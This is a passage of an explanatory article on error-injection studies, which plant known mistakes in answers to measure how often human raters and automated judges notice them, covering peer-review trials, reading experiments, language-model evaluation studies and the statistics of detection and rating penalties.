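# Do human raters notice planted mistakes in long answers? Error-injection studies and what they show

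## What is an error-injection study, and why plant mistakes on purpose?

In an error-injection study, researchers take a text they know to be good, deliberately put a mistake into it, and ask people to assess it. They then measure whether the readers notice the mistake and how much it lowers their opinion of the text. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the method to the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use people's opinions of these answers to compare and train models, so it matters what influences those opinions.

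The difficulty is greatest with long-form answers, meaning replies of a paragraph or more to an open question. There are many good ways to explain why a currency collapsed or how a vaccine works, so a computer can't mark an explanation against a key as it would a multiple-choice test, and developers ask people to judge it instead.

### How human ratings are collected and used

People rate long answers in two main ways. In single scoring, a rater reads one answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5, either for overall quality or separately for accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. An advantage of comparisons is that two people who disagree about what deserves a 4 can still agree on which answer is better. Some raters are crowd workers, whom companies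 recruit and pay online without regard to their knowledge of the subject. Others are experts, chosen for their education or subject knowledge, and some are users who click on the answer they like.

To rank models, an evaluator collects many comparisons and works out a strength for each model from them. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A's answer is

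P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the stronger model's chance to about 73%. The evaluator finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices, then ranks the models by strength. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranked models from its visitors' votes on pairs of answers.

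Training can use the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which should give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also use language models instead of people to judge answers, but they commonly evaluate these judges by how well they agree with human raters.

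The training data records only that a rater preferred answer A to answer B, not whether the rater checked the dates or merely liked the tidy paragraphs. If raters choose a false answer as often as the correct version, training on their choices does not discourage the error. If they choose the false answer more often, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident, training pushes the model towards it.

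### What a planted error adds

Suppose raters read 100 answers from a model and approve 90. They may have caught all ten answers that contained mistakes, or they may have caught only ten of forty. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so without knowing which answers contain mistakes, we can't tell how many the raters missed.

One remedy is to have experts first mark the natural errors in the answers, which are the mistakes a model makes unprompted while trying to answer well. This is slow, and experts miss things too. Answers with natural errors also probably differ from sound answers in other ways. They may be longer, for example, or respond to harder questions. If raters give them lower scores, any of those differences could be the reason.

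Planting an error gets round both problems. The experimenters start from an original answer, one that they have checked and found correct, and make an altered answer from it that differs in a single known respect. Take this invented reply to the question of why we always see the same side of the Moon:

> The Moon turns on its axis once in about 27 days, which is also the time it takes to go around the Earth, so the same side always faces us. Over a very long time, the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched. The far side gets as much sunlight as the near side, but nobody can see it from the ground.

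The experimenters alter the answer by changing "the Earth's gravity" to "the Sun's gravity". It now gives a false cause for the central fact, but its length, grammar and tone stay the same. Suppose one group of raters gives the original an average of 4.4 out of 5, and a similar group gives the altered answer 4.3. The rating penalty is the first average minus the second, or 0.1. If there are enough raters to rule out chance, the changed word must have caused the difference. The experimenters can also ask raters to flag anything false and then calculate the detection rate, which is the share of answers with planted errors that raters flag as wrong.

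Planting mistakes makes a study somewhat less realistic, because a person chooses each mistake, and it may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make. The study also depends on the original answer being correct. If that answer already contained an error nobody had found, a rater who objected to it might wrongly be judged careless.

### The BMJ peer-review trial

Error-injection studies are much older than language models. Medical editors used them to examine peer review, in which researchers judge a manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. The best-documented case is a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. It is a useful benchmark because the readers were experts whose task was to find fault.

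For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of different ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and took out references to the study's location. They then put 14 errors into each paper, nine they classed as major and five as minor. About half of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed agreed to take part. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and had the journal's standard guidance and three weeks to review each one. Two researchers, who did not know who had written each review, read them all and counted the major errors reported in each. Their counts agreed closely.

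*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, gives the fullest results and covers 607 reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. On average, then, these experienced readers reported at most about a third of the major errors. Dropout may explain part of the slight rise, since reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

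In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups, which means the groups may differ from the start. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, but for each paper, fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context. Because detection varied a good deal by type of error, a different selection of planted errors would have changed the average of two or three.

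These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because the researchers could count only what reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to go on. Trisha Greenhalgh, who unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* experiment of this kind, described in Times Higher Education how she had stopped in this way. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had reported that he sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers and that none spotted more than five. Greenhalgh's review had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered a fuller list on request. That review would score three out of eight in a count of errors, even though it clearly rejected the paper.

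The trial's figures also show that a reader can reach the right overall judgment after reporting only a fraction of the faults. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation because they had made the papers so poor. On the second paper, reviewers without training reported an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejection. The other 24% did not, despite the nine major errors.

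The trial tested whether training helps. One group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-taught package by post, and a third had neither. Two to three months later, on the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, a difference of roughly one error out of nine. About six months after that, on the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71 in the same order, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for earlier performance and the number of comparisons. Training also made reviewers somewhat more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper. About four in five reviewers in each trained group had expected their reviews to improve.

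Later research has not changed this picture much. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 Cochrane systematic review of ten randomised trials, concluded that training may bring little or no improvement in the quality of peer review. Only one trial, with 418 reviewers, supplied figures on error detection. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, a result Cochrane rated as low certainty. This is almost certainly the *BMJ* trial again, since the number of errors and the averages match those for its third paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, also gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three *BMJ* papers. The Cochrane figure should therefore not count as independent evidence that training helps people catch planted errors.

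### Contradictions that readers miss

Missing knowledge can explain some missed errors, because a reviewer of a medical trial needs to know how trials work and a rater of the Moon answer needs to know some astronomy. Experiments on reading suggest that people also overlook mistakes they could find using only the text in front of them.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short expository texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. The third had no contradiction. In the politics text, for example, one sentence described voters' shifting party loyalties and preferences, and the next explained "this stability". The students knew they were to search for contradictions, and an experimenter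 had already pointed out the ones in a practice text. They read at their own pace, could look back whenever they liked, and afterwards rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 4.

The experiment varied how much of each text students read and how the contradiction was worded. Half the students read only the final paragraph, and half read it after two introductory paragraphs. In one version, the false information appeared as something already established ("this stability"), and in the other as a new conclusion at the end of the sentence. A detection counted only if the student wrote down the numbers of both conflicting sentences and explained the conflict. Each row below is based on 47 students.

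| Length of text | How the contradiction was worded | Missed it | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already established | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As already established | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 62% | 51% |

The last column shows what Glenberg and colleagues call the illusion of knowing, in which a reader misses the contradiction and believes the text made sense. In the hardest condition, this happened to half the students. Students were not generally more reluctant to report problems in longer texts, since the rate of false reports on sound texts rose from 17% for one paragraph to 30% for three.

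The researchers' explanation is that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, rather than checking continuously. Readers look in the earlier text for anything a sentence treats as already established, and so notice a mismatch, but they simply add whatever is presented as new. The experiment tested this idea only indirectly, with three short texts and students who were earning course credit. If the idea is right, it matters for long-form answers, which consist largely of statements that are new to the person who asked. The effect of the extra paragraphs is also relevant, though the researchers thought it might reverse for readers with a different goal, such as preparing for an essay exam.

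### Noticing a mistake and marking it down

Both experiments recorded the errors each reader reported and the reader's overall judgment, which was either a recommendation on the paper or a rating of comprehension. Studies of language models often collect only the overall judgment, and a rating alone doesn't show whether the rater noticed an error. If the altered Moon answer scores almost as well as the original, the raters may have missed the change from Earth to Sun, or they may have seen it and decided that an otherwise clear explanation still deserved a 4.

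Raters who miss errors may need more time, better sources or more knowledge of the subject. Raters who notice an error but forgive it may need different instructions about how much weight to give accuracy, unless the error was too small to matter. An experimenter who plants a mistake therefore needs to find out both whether the raters noticed it and whether noticing it changed their ratings.

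## How are mistakes planted, and how is their effect measured?

The invented Moon example changes one word and compares two averages. A real study needs dozens of such pairs, and the experimenters' choices in making them strongly affect how many errors raters catch. A detection rate or rating penalty is hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

### Choosing and checking the original answers

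Experimenters start with questions their raters can reasonably judge. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, kept 40 of the 80 questions in a public chatbot test set. They dropped mathematics, coding and estimation because judging those takes extra effort or expertise, and role-play and creative writing because judging those depends so much on taste. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, avoided politics, religion and obscure trivia. The results of such studies therefore apply mainly to uncontroversial general knowledge.

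The original answers can come from a reference work or a language model. A model's answers are closer to what raters normally see, but someone has to check them. Nahar and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each question and compared every answer with relevant sources. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used answers from GPT-4 Turbo and checked a random quarter of them. They were testing whether automated judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people, gave an answer a lower score after it was made worse. They argued that the quality of the originals was not critical for this purpose.

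If an original answer contains an undiscovered mistake, its score can still be compared with that of the copy, since an answer with one error should still beat a copy with two. But the undiscovered mistake can inflate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of presumed correct answers that raters flag as wrong, because a rater who spots it is counted as raising a false alarm.

### Choosing what to change

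The alteration depends on what the experimenters want to learn. Here are some possibilities for the Moon answer.

| Alteration | Change to the Moon answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "The Earth's gravity" becomes "the Sun's gravity" | Almost nothing visible |
| Deletion | The sentence about gravity slowing the spin disappears | The answer gets shorter |
| Padding | An extra sentence repeats that the same side always faces us | The answer gets longer |
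| Formatting | The three sentences become bullet points under a heading | The answer looks more organised |
| Language error | "Always faces us" becomes "always face us" | The writer seems less careful |

Doddapaneni and colleagues planted a much wider range of mistakes, with 1,884 damaged answers in 22 categories. They replaced names, changed dates by a century, reversed facts, removed necessary facts, used the wrong formula in a calculation, and ignored the requested format.

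Two edits of the same size can differ greatly in how bad they seem. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 25 university students rated short Chinese descriptions of photographs from 0 to 100. Native speakers had planted one error in each description by changing a single character. When the students could see the photograph, the estimated average rating was about 53 for a wrong age or a wrong item of clothing, about 33 for a wrong colour and about 25 for a wrong gender. The students never rated the correct descriptions, so we can compare the errors with each other but can't calculate how much each one lowered the rating.

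It also matters whether the rest of the answer reveals the error. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a 2026 experiment, 24 people judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. The researchers planted errors in the final conclusions of seven answers and left the earlier reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion didn't follow. The altered Moon answer contains nothing that would help a reader who didn't already know the astronomy.

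Some experimenters discard errors that are too easy to find. For *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of errors in scientific papers, two language models inserted errors into 623 papers. The researchers then removed invalid errors and made a first pass to remove easy ones, which left 3,373 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 errors and 1,722 of GPT-5's 9,154. Removing easy errors makes the test more demanding, but it also lowers the detection rate by design.

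### Editing a phrase or rewriting the answer

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applied the linguistic idea of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single respect, to summaries of news articles. The researchers paid crowd workers to edit each summary as little as possible while introducing one claim that the article did not support. In a summary about football clubs that needed more "homegrown" players, for example, the worker changed the word to "foreign". The collection contains 889 pairs. For 693 of them, the researchers told the worker which of seven types of error to make, and for the other 196 the workers could choose. The researchers then checked the prescribed errors and relabelled the 16% that were of the wrong type.

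Ma and colleagues chose not to use summaries in which models had made mistakes unprompted, as earlier collections did, because such summaries vary in length, content and number of errors. If an automatic scoring method gives one of these summaries a low score, it is hard to know which error, if any, was responsible. Ma and colleagues also wanted to test scoring methods on errors that people had written.

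The instructions affected how hard the errors were to detect. One article described thieves who entered a building through a lift shaft shared by several businesses. A worker told which type of error to make wrote that the thieves had used the staircase. Another worker, who was free to choose, changed the "communal" lift shaft to a "private" one. Of the 12 automatic methods, nine scored the staircase version lower than the original, but only four scored the "private" version lower.

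Wu and Aji instead had GPT-4 write a complete new answer for each condition, such as one with minor factual errors or one in the English of an intermediate learner. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for, so they reviewed all the answers and revised them where necessary.

When the answer with errors is written from scratch, it differs from the correct answer in more than its errors. For a question about coping with stress, the correct answer recommended exercise, a healthy diet, sleep and a support network. The version with minor errors suggested tennis, yoga or a marathon, ten hours of sleep, no caffeine, and meditation with a professional called John Zen. A rater might well prefer the more concrete suggestions without considering whether John Zen exists. The difference in ratings would then combine the effect of the errors with the effect of the different advice.

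Minimal edits work poorly in side-by-side comparisons because they draw attention to the planted mistake. A rater who would have read past "the Sun's gravity" is much more likely to notice it when the other answer is identical except for "the Earth's gravity". Two separately written answers are closer to what raters ordinarily compare. Minimal edits are therefore best suited to single scoring, where each rater sees only one version.

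### A worked case: five versions of one answer

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, developed a procedure that turns one correct answer into five versions, A0 to A4, with more false details at each level. They used it to test automatic methods of scoring factual accuracy, but experimenters could give the same versions to people. Their material was 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers of 250 to 700 characters, mostly from Wikipedia. The procedure has six steps:

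1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer to produce A0.
2. A program analyses the grammar and marks phrases that probably carry facts, such as dates, numbers and objects of verbs. It skips the subjects of sentences, since changing those could wreck the answer.
3. The program discards any phrase that shares a significant word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top part of the list, for example 80%.
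5. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important facts.
6. A language model falsifies the first group to produce A1, then the second group as well to produce A2, and so on up to A4.

In the last step, the researchers tell the model to choose plausible replacements, such as one country for another, and to leave the rest of the text unchanged apart from small grammatical adjustments.

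One of the questions is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The answer describes Independence Day, and changes as follows.

| Level | Main changes |
|---|---|
| A0 | None: the holiday marks the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, when the colonies left British rule |
| A1 | The date of adoption becomes August 5, 1776 |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781, and a vote "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
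| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", the adoption becomes "a proposal", and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2 |
| A4 | British rule becomes Spanish rule, and the new nation becomes "the United States of the Colonies" |

The number of errors rises steadily, but the answer to the question stays correct until A4. A rater who wanted to know which country had ruled the colonies could reasonably give A1, A2 and A3 good marks. Readers could also notice two contradictions in A1 without knowing the history: the Fourth of July commemorates an event on August 5, and a vote on July 2 took place "two days earlier". However, students in the study by Glenberg and colleagues often missed contradictions of this sort. A2 adds the phrase "On that moment", and the poor English might itself lower a rating.

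Gharsallah and colleagues point out similar problems in other answers. An answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate gains more and more false details but still correctly says that the vice president has the casting vote. In another answer, the first alteration changes a song's composer from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still says that Foster composed it.

To check the procedure, the researchers had a human expert write versions A0 to A4 for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the expert's version with the automatic one at each level, 100 pairs in all, without knowing which was which. They could choose the version that better suited the intended level of error, accept both, or reject both. The researchers counted 85% of the pairs as ties. Ties were likely at A0, which contains no errors, and 95% of those pairs tied, compared with 82.5% of the other 80.

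These ties include pairs on which the evaluators disagreed. Both evaluators accepted both versions in just 32 of the 80 pairs. Their agreement was little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.113, where 1 means perfect agreement. By the researchers' own scoring, the automatic errors were no worse than the expert's, within a margin they had set in advance. This is reasonable evidence that a language model can produce errors of roughly the intended severity, though it rests on 20 questions and two evaluators who agreed on only about half of the pairs. It doesn't show whether either set of errors resembles the mistakes models make naturally.

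Ma and colleagues said they collected minimal pairs for *BUMP* because they needed to isolate individual errors. Gharsallah and colleagues instead write that *BUMP* used human editors because model errors had proved systematically different from human ones, a difference that Ma and colleagues did find.

With a graded series, researchers can check whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate. The best-performing method in the experiment breaks an answer into separate claims and compares them with the correct answer. Its scores had a correlation of −0.87 with the level of error, where −1 would be a perfectly steady fall. For language models that simply gave the answer a mark, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, even though they were also given the correct answer. The experiment collected no human ratings of quality, so it doesn't show whether people would score the answers the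 same way.

### Checking that the error is real and acts alone

A language model asked to plant an error may fail to do so. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes described an alteration correctly and then left it out of the text. Students therefore compared every altered answer with its original and decided whether the change deserved a lower score. Other researchers check a sample. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual audit of 40 errors planted in scientific papers.

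Nahar and colleagues used two language models to check the altered answers automatically. They kept a question only if both models agreed that none of its altered answers entailed the original, meaning that the original didn't follow from any of them. This removes alterations that leave the meaning intact, but it can't prove that an altered answer is false. An answer with a fact deleted, for example, would no longer entail the original, yet everything in it could still be true.

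An edit that plants an error may also make a sentence clumsy or change its tone, and this may lower the rating rather than the error itself. For example, when the correct answer to one of Nahar and colleagues' questions was "white", the version with a minor error had "pale violet hue" and also added the word "surprisingly". Experimenters can measure this side effect with a sham edit, which changes the wording but not the quality. In the Moon answer, they could replace "the Earth's gravity" with "the pull of the Earth".

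Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used sham edits in a test of research proposals written by language models. They took 20 proposals and damaged one part at a time: the connection to earlier research, the measure that would settle the question, or the result that would prove the idea wrong. For each damaged version, they also made a sham edit of the same part in a similar style. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the clean proposal with each edited version. The researchers then calculated what they call the sham-adjusted preference:

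adjusted preference = P(clean wins against damaged) − P(clean wins against sham)

Suppose raters preferred the original text to the damaged version in 55% of comparisons, and to the sham, which was rewritten without a planted mistake, in 20%. The adjusted preference would be 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. Without the sham, the experimenters would have attributed all 55% to the damage, when some of it could have come from rewriting the text. For single ratings, they can make the same adjustment by comparing the damaged version's average rating with the sham's instead of the original's.

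In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge called a tie in all 120 comparisons between a clean proposal and a sham, so adjusting for the sham edits left the overall preference unchanged at 0.621. This suggests that the judge was responding to the damage. The edits had some weaknesses. Eight of the 20 cases failed a check for naturalness and needed replacement material, and two automatic validators agreed only 65.6% of the time on which part an edit had damaged. People may be more sensitive to rewording than this judge was, so a study of human raters needs its own sham edits.

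Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 altered answers that should not lose marks, some of them paraphrases and others failed attempts to plant an error. Gharsallah and colleagues have a partial control in A0, a paraphrase. All five versions derive from it, so the paraphrasing can't explain a difference between A0 and A1. However, they have no control for the later replacements, and they list fact-preserving edits as a next step.

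### Deciding who sees which version

Someone who rates both the original and the altered Moon answer will probably notice the change on the second reading, so experimenters give different versions to different people. Nahar and colleagues used a Latin square. For each question, one group sees the original answer, another sees a minor error and a third sees a major error. For the next question, each group gets a different version. Each person rated 18 answers, six of each kind, and never saw the same question twice. Every question appeared in all three versions across the groups, so its difficulty could not favour one version.

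With this arrangement, two-thirds of the answers contained planted errors, which may have made people more suspicious than usual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) kept errors sparser by spreading 12 of them across three copies of each scientific paper, and added a clean fourth copy to measure false alarms.

What raters know about the task also matters. Sun and colleagues told their students that an AI system had written the descriptions but did not mention errors. Nahar and colleagues let people like, dislike or share each answer before asking how accurate it was, because a question about accuracy can change how people respond. For the same reason, they never asked whether people already knew the answer. Experimenters who want both a natural rating and a detection rate should therefore collect the rating first.

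Raters who compare two versions can be influenced by the order in which they see them. Wu and Aji presented every pair in both orders. So did Wang and colleagues, whose main experiment compared 1,200 pairs of undamaged proposals. For 250 of those pairs, the automated judge either changed its choice when the order was reversed or called a tie at least once.

Showing raters a correct version can also affect how they score a single text. In an earlier experiment on image descriptions, people saw the photograph, the faulty description and the correct one together, and gave colour errors the lowest ratings. Sun and colleagues showed the photograph and the faulty description without the correct one, and gender errors received the lowest ratings. They suggest that this change may partly explain the different result, although they also tested people in a laboratory instead of recruiting them online.

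### Rating penalties

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) collected human-written directions, averaging 54 words, for 340 routes through virtual buildings and used simple rules to alter them. Three people tried to follow each set of directions, then rated it from 1 (far too many mistakes to follow) to 5 (no mistakes). The study is an unusually informative example of rating penalties because the researchers could compare the ratings with how well people followed the directions.

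| Version | Average rating | Rating penalty | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | – | 75.1% |
| Direction words swapped, such as left and right | 3.67 | 0.58 | 58.9% |
| Objects or places swapped | 3.33 | 0.92 | 51.3% |
| Phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 3.85 | 0.40 | 62.6% |

The alterations that caused the most failures also lowered ratings the most, so the ratings at least partly reflected how well the directions worked. But these raters had an advantage over people who judge explanations, because following a false instruction can reveal the mistake, for example by leading to a wall, while reading a false claim such as "the Sun slowed the Moon's spin" has no immediate consequence that would reveal it.

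### Win rates and Elo ratings

For side-by-side comparisons, the simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons a version wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. If raters choose the original in 45 of 100 comparisons, choose the altered answer in 30 and call 25 ties, the original's win rate is 57.5%.

With many versions, researchers often convert the results to Elo ratings. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

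E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of Bradley–Terry strength. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. After each comparison, A's rating changes according to

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K, which Wu and Aji set at 32, controls how far a single result can move the rating. Suppose the original answers have a rating of 1,100 and the altered ones 1,000. If a rater prefers an original answer, the originals' rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points. It falls by about 20 points if the rater prefers the altered answer, and by about 4 if there is a tie. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the order shuffled.

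An Elo rating summarises a version's results against every other version in the study. To find out how often raters preferred an original to its own altered copy, we need the win rate for that pairing instead. A small gap between two ratings could mean that raters called many ties because they saw no difference, or that they had firm preferences that cancelled out.

### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

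A detection rate can mislead if we don't also know the false-alarm rate. A rater who flags every answer will catch every planted error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between a rater's ability to tell true answers from false ones and their general readiness to flag answers.

The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of being wrong, and that the rater flags it when the impression passes a certain threshold. The impressions from correct answers form a bell curve, and those from answers with planted errors form another of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). We can estimate it from the two rates:

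d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, 60% of the area under the curve lies below the point 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.60) is 0.25. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell the two kinds of answer apart.

A rater who flags 60% of the answers with planted errors and 40% of the correct ones has a d′ of 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. A rater who flags 30% and 10% has a d′ of −0.524 − (−1.282), or about 0.76. On this measure, the second rater discriminates better despite catching half as many errors, but needs a stronger impression that an answer is wrong before flagging it.

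Simpler measures don't distinguish the two raters. Both have a detection rate 20 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, and if half the answers contain errors, both judge 60% of the answers correctly. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke) discusses this problem in research on misinformation. A study that measures only how well people spot falsehoods can't show whether an intervention has improved their judgment or made them distrust everything. The paper also criticises differences between average ratings, because these depend on people's thresholds for responding. A rating penalty has the same weakness. Someone who gives nearly every answer a 4 or a 5 can't produce a large penalty, however well they tell good answers from bad.

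The second rater's higher d′ depends on assuming two equally wide bell curves, and it doesn't necessarily make this rater more useful. A hospital might prefer the person who catches more errors, despite the extra false alarms. The formula also fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in small studies such as *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, which had eight correct answers per person. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, which turns zero false alarms out of eight into 0.5 out of 9, or about 6%. It is safest to report the detection and false-alarm rates alongside d′.

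### How many ratings a study needs

Ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to planted errors, so a study needs enough of them to distinguish a real penalty from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none. For two separate groups, the number of ratings needed in each is approximately

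n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the rating penalty divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations, n is 15.68 / 0.04, or about 390 ratings per group. A penalty of 0.5 standard deviations needs only about 63, but one of 0.1 needs nearly 1,600. If ratings of the Moon answer had a standard deviation of 0.8, the invented penalty of 0.1 points would require about 1,000 ratings of each version.

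With 50 ratings per group, a study would detect a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in six, so finding no statistically significant difference would be weak evidence that raters had ignored the errors. Nahar and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 314 participants for a 98% chance of detecting a small effect. They recruited 507 and had 419 left after removing incomplete, rushed, inattentive and possibly duplicate responses.

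The formula treats every rating as independent, but ratings by the same person tend to be similar. Suppose each person rates ten answers, either all original or all altered, and differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in ratings. The study would then need 2.8 times as many ratings, or about 1,100 per group. Giving everyone a mixture of original and altered answers to different questions, as Nahar and colleagues did, is more efficient because a harsh rater then lowers both averages. Sun and colleagues analysed their repeated ratings with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that can allow for these differences between people.

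The number of questions also matters. A thousand ratings of the Moon answer could show precisely how people respond to that one false sentence, but would show little about how they respond to errors in general.

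## Did raters in the "Style Over Substance" study prefer false answers to short or ungrammatical ones?

Wu and Aji concluded that people rate answers with factual errors more highly than answers that are too short or contain bad grammar. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published it in January 2025 at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. In between, they added a group of expert raters, whose choices contradict part of the conclusion. Crowd workers did prefer false answers to short ones, but the results are too close to show whether they also preferred false answers to ungrammatical ones. Experts preferred both short and ungrammatical answers to those with major factual errors.

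### The answers and the raters

GPT-4 answered each of the 40 questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. It wrote each kind of answer in about 100 words and again in about 50, which makes 12 versions and 66 possible pairs per question. Showing every pair in both orders takes 66 × 2 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons.

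The 377 crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and all had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They made an average of 14 comparisons each, and each comparison received about one judgment. The published paper describes all the workers as living in the United States. Wu and Aji's earlier preprint, which had no expert raters, lists five English-speaking countries. The crowd's ratings are the same in both versions.

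Workers saw a question with two answers side by side and chose the better one or a tie. They could submit after 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers carefully. Nobody asked them to flag errors, so the study did not measure how often they noticed them.

The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. That requirement concerns general education, so an expert might know no more than a crowd worker about vaccines or economic policy. The experts also attended two tutorials on how to judge the answers. If they judged better than the crowd, the tutorials may explain the difference as much as the degrees do. Each expert made ten comparisons in about 20 minutes, for a total of 200.

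### Ratings and expected win rates

The table gives the overall Elo ratings for the 100-word versions and the short correct answer. The last two columns give the correct 100-word answer's expected win rate against each version, calculated from the gap in their ratings.

| Version | Crowd Elo | Expert Elo | Correct answer's expected win rate, crowd | Correct answer's expected win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
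| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | – | – |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 67% | 68% |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 58% | 69% |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 57% | 53% |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 1108 | 61% | 58% |

Crowd workers and experts differ most over major errors. An expert would choose the correct answer over one with several major errors 83% of the time. A crowd worker would do so only 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Neither group cared much about a single minor error.

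The text of both the preprint and the published paper gives the range of the crowd's ratings as 926 to 1086, but the tables in both show a range of 921 to 1091. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### What the crowd preferred

The crowd gave long answers with several major errors a rating of 1025 and short correct answers 970. The gap of 55 points means that the false answer should win about 58% of the time. To judge whether a gap like this could be due to chance, we can estimate its standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation. With 80 comparisons for each pair of versions, 12 versions and fairly even contests, the standard error of the difference between two ratings is roughly

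(400 / ln 10) × √(8 / (80 × 12)) ≈ 16 points

A gap of more than about 31 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this suggests because the comparisons share 40 questions and 377 workers, but a 55-point gap is still fairly convincing. The crowd also rated the short version lower for all six kinds of answer, by 72 to 121 points (93 on average).

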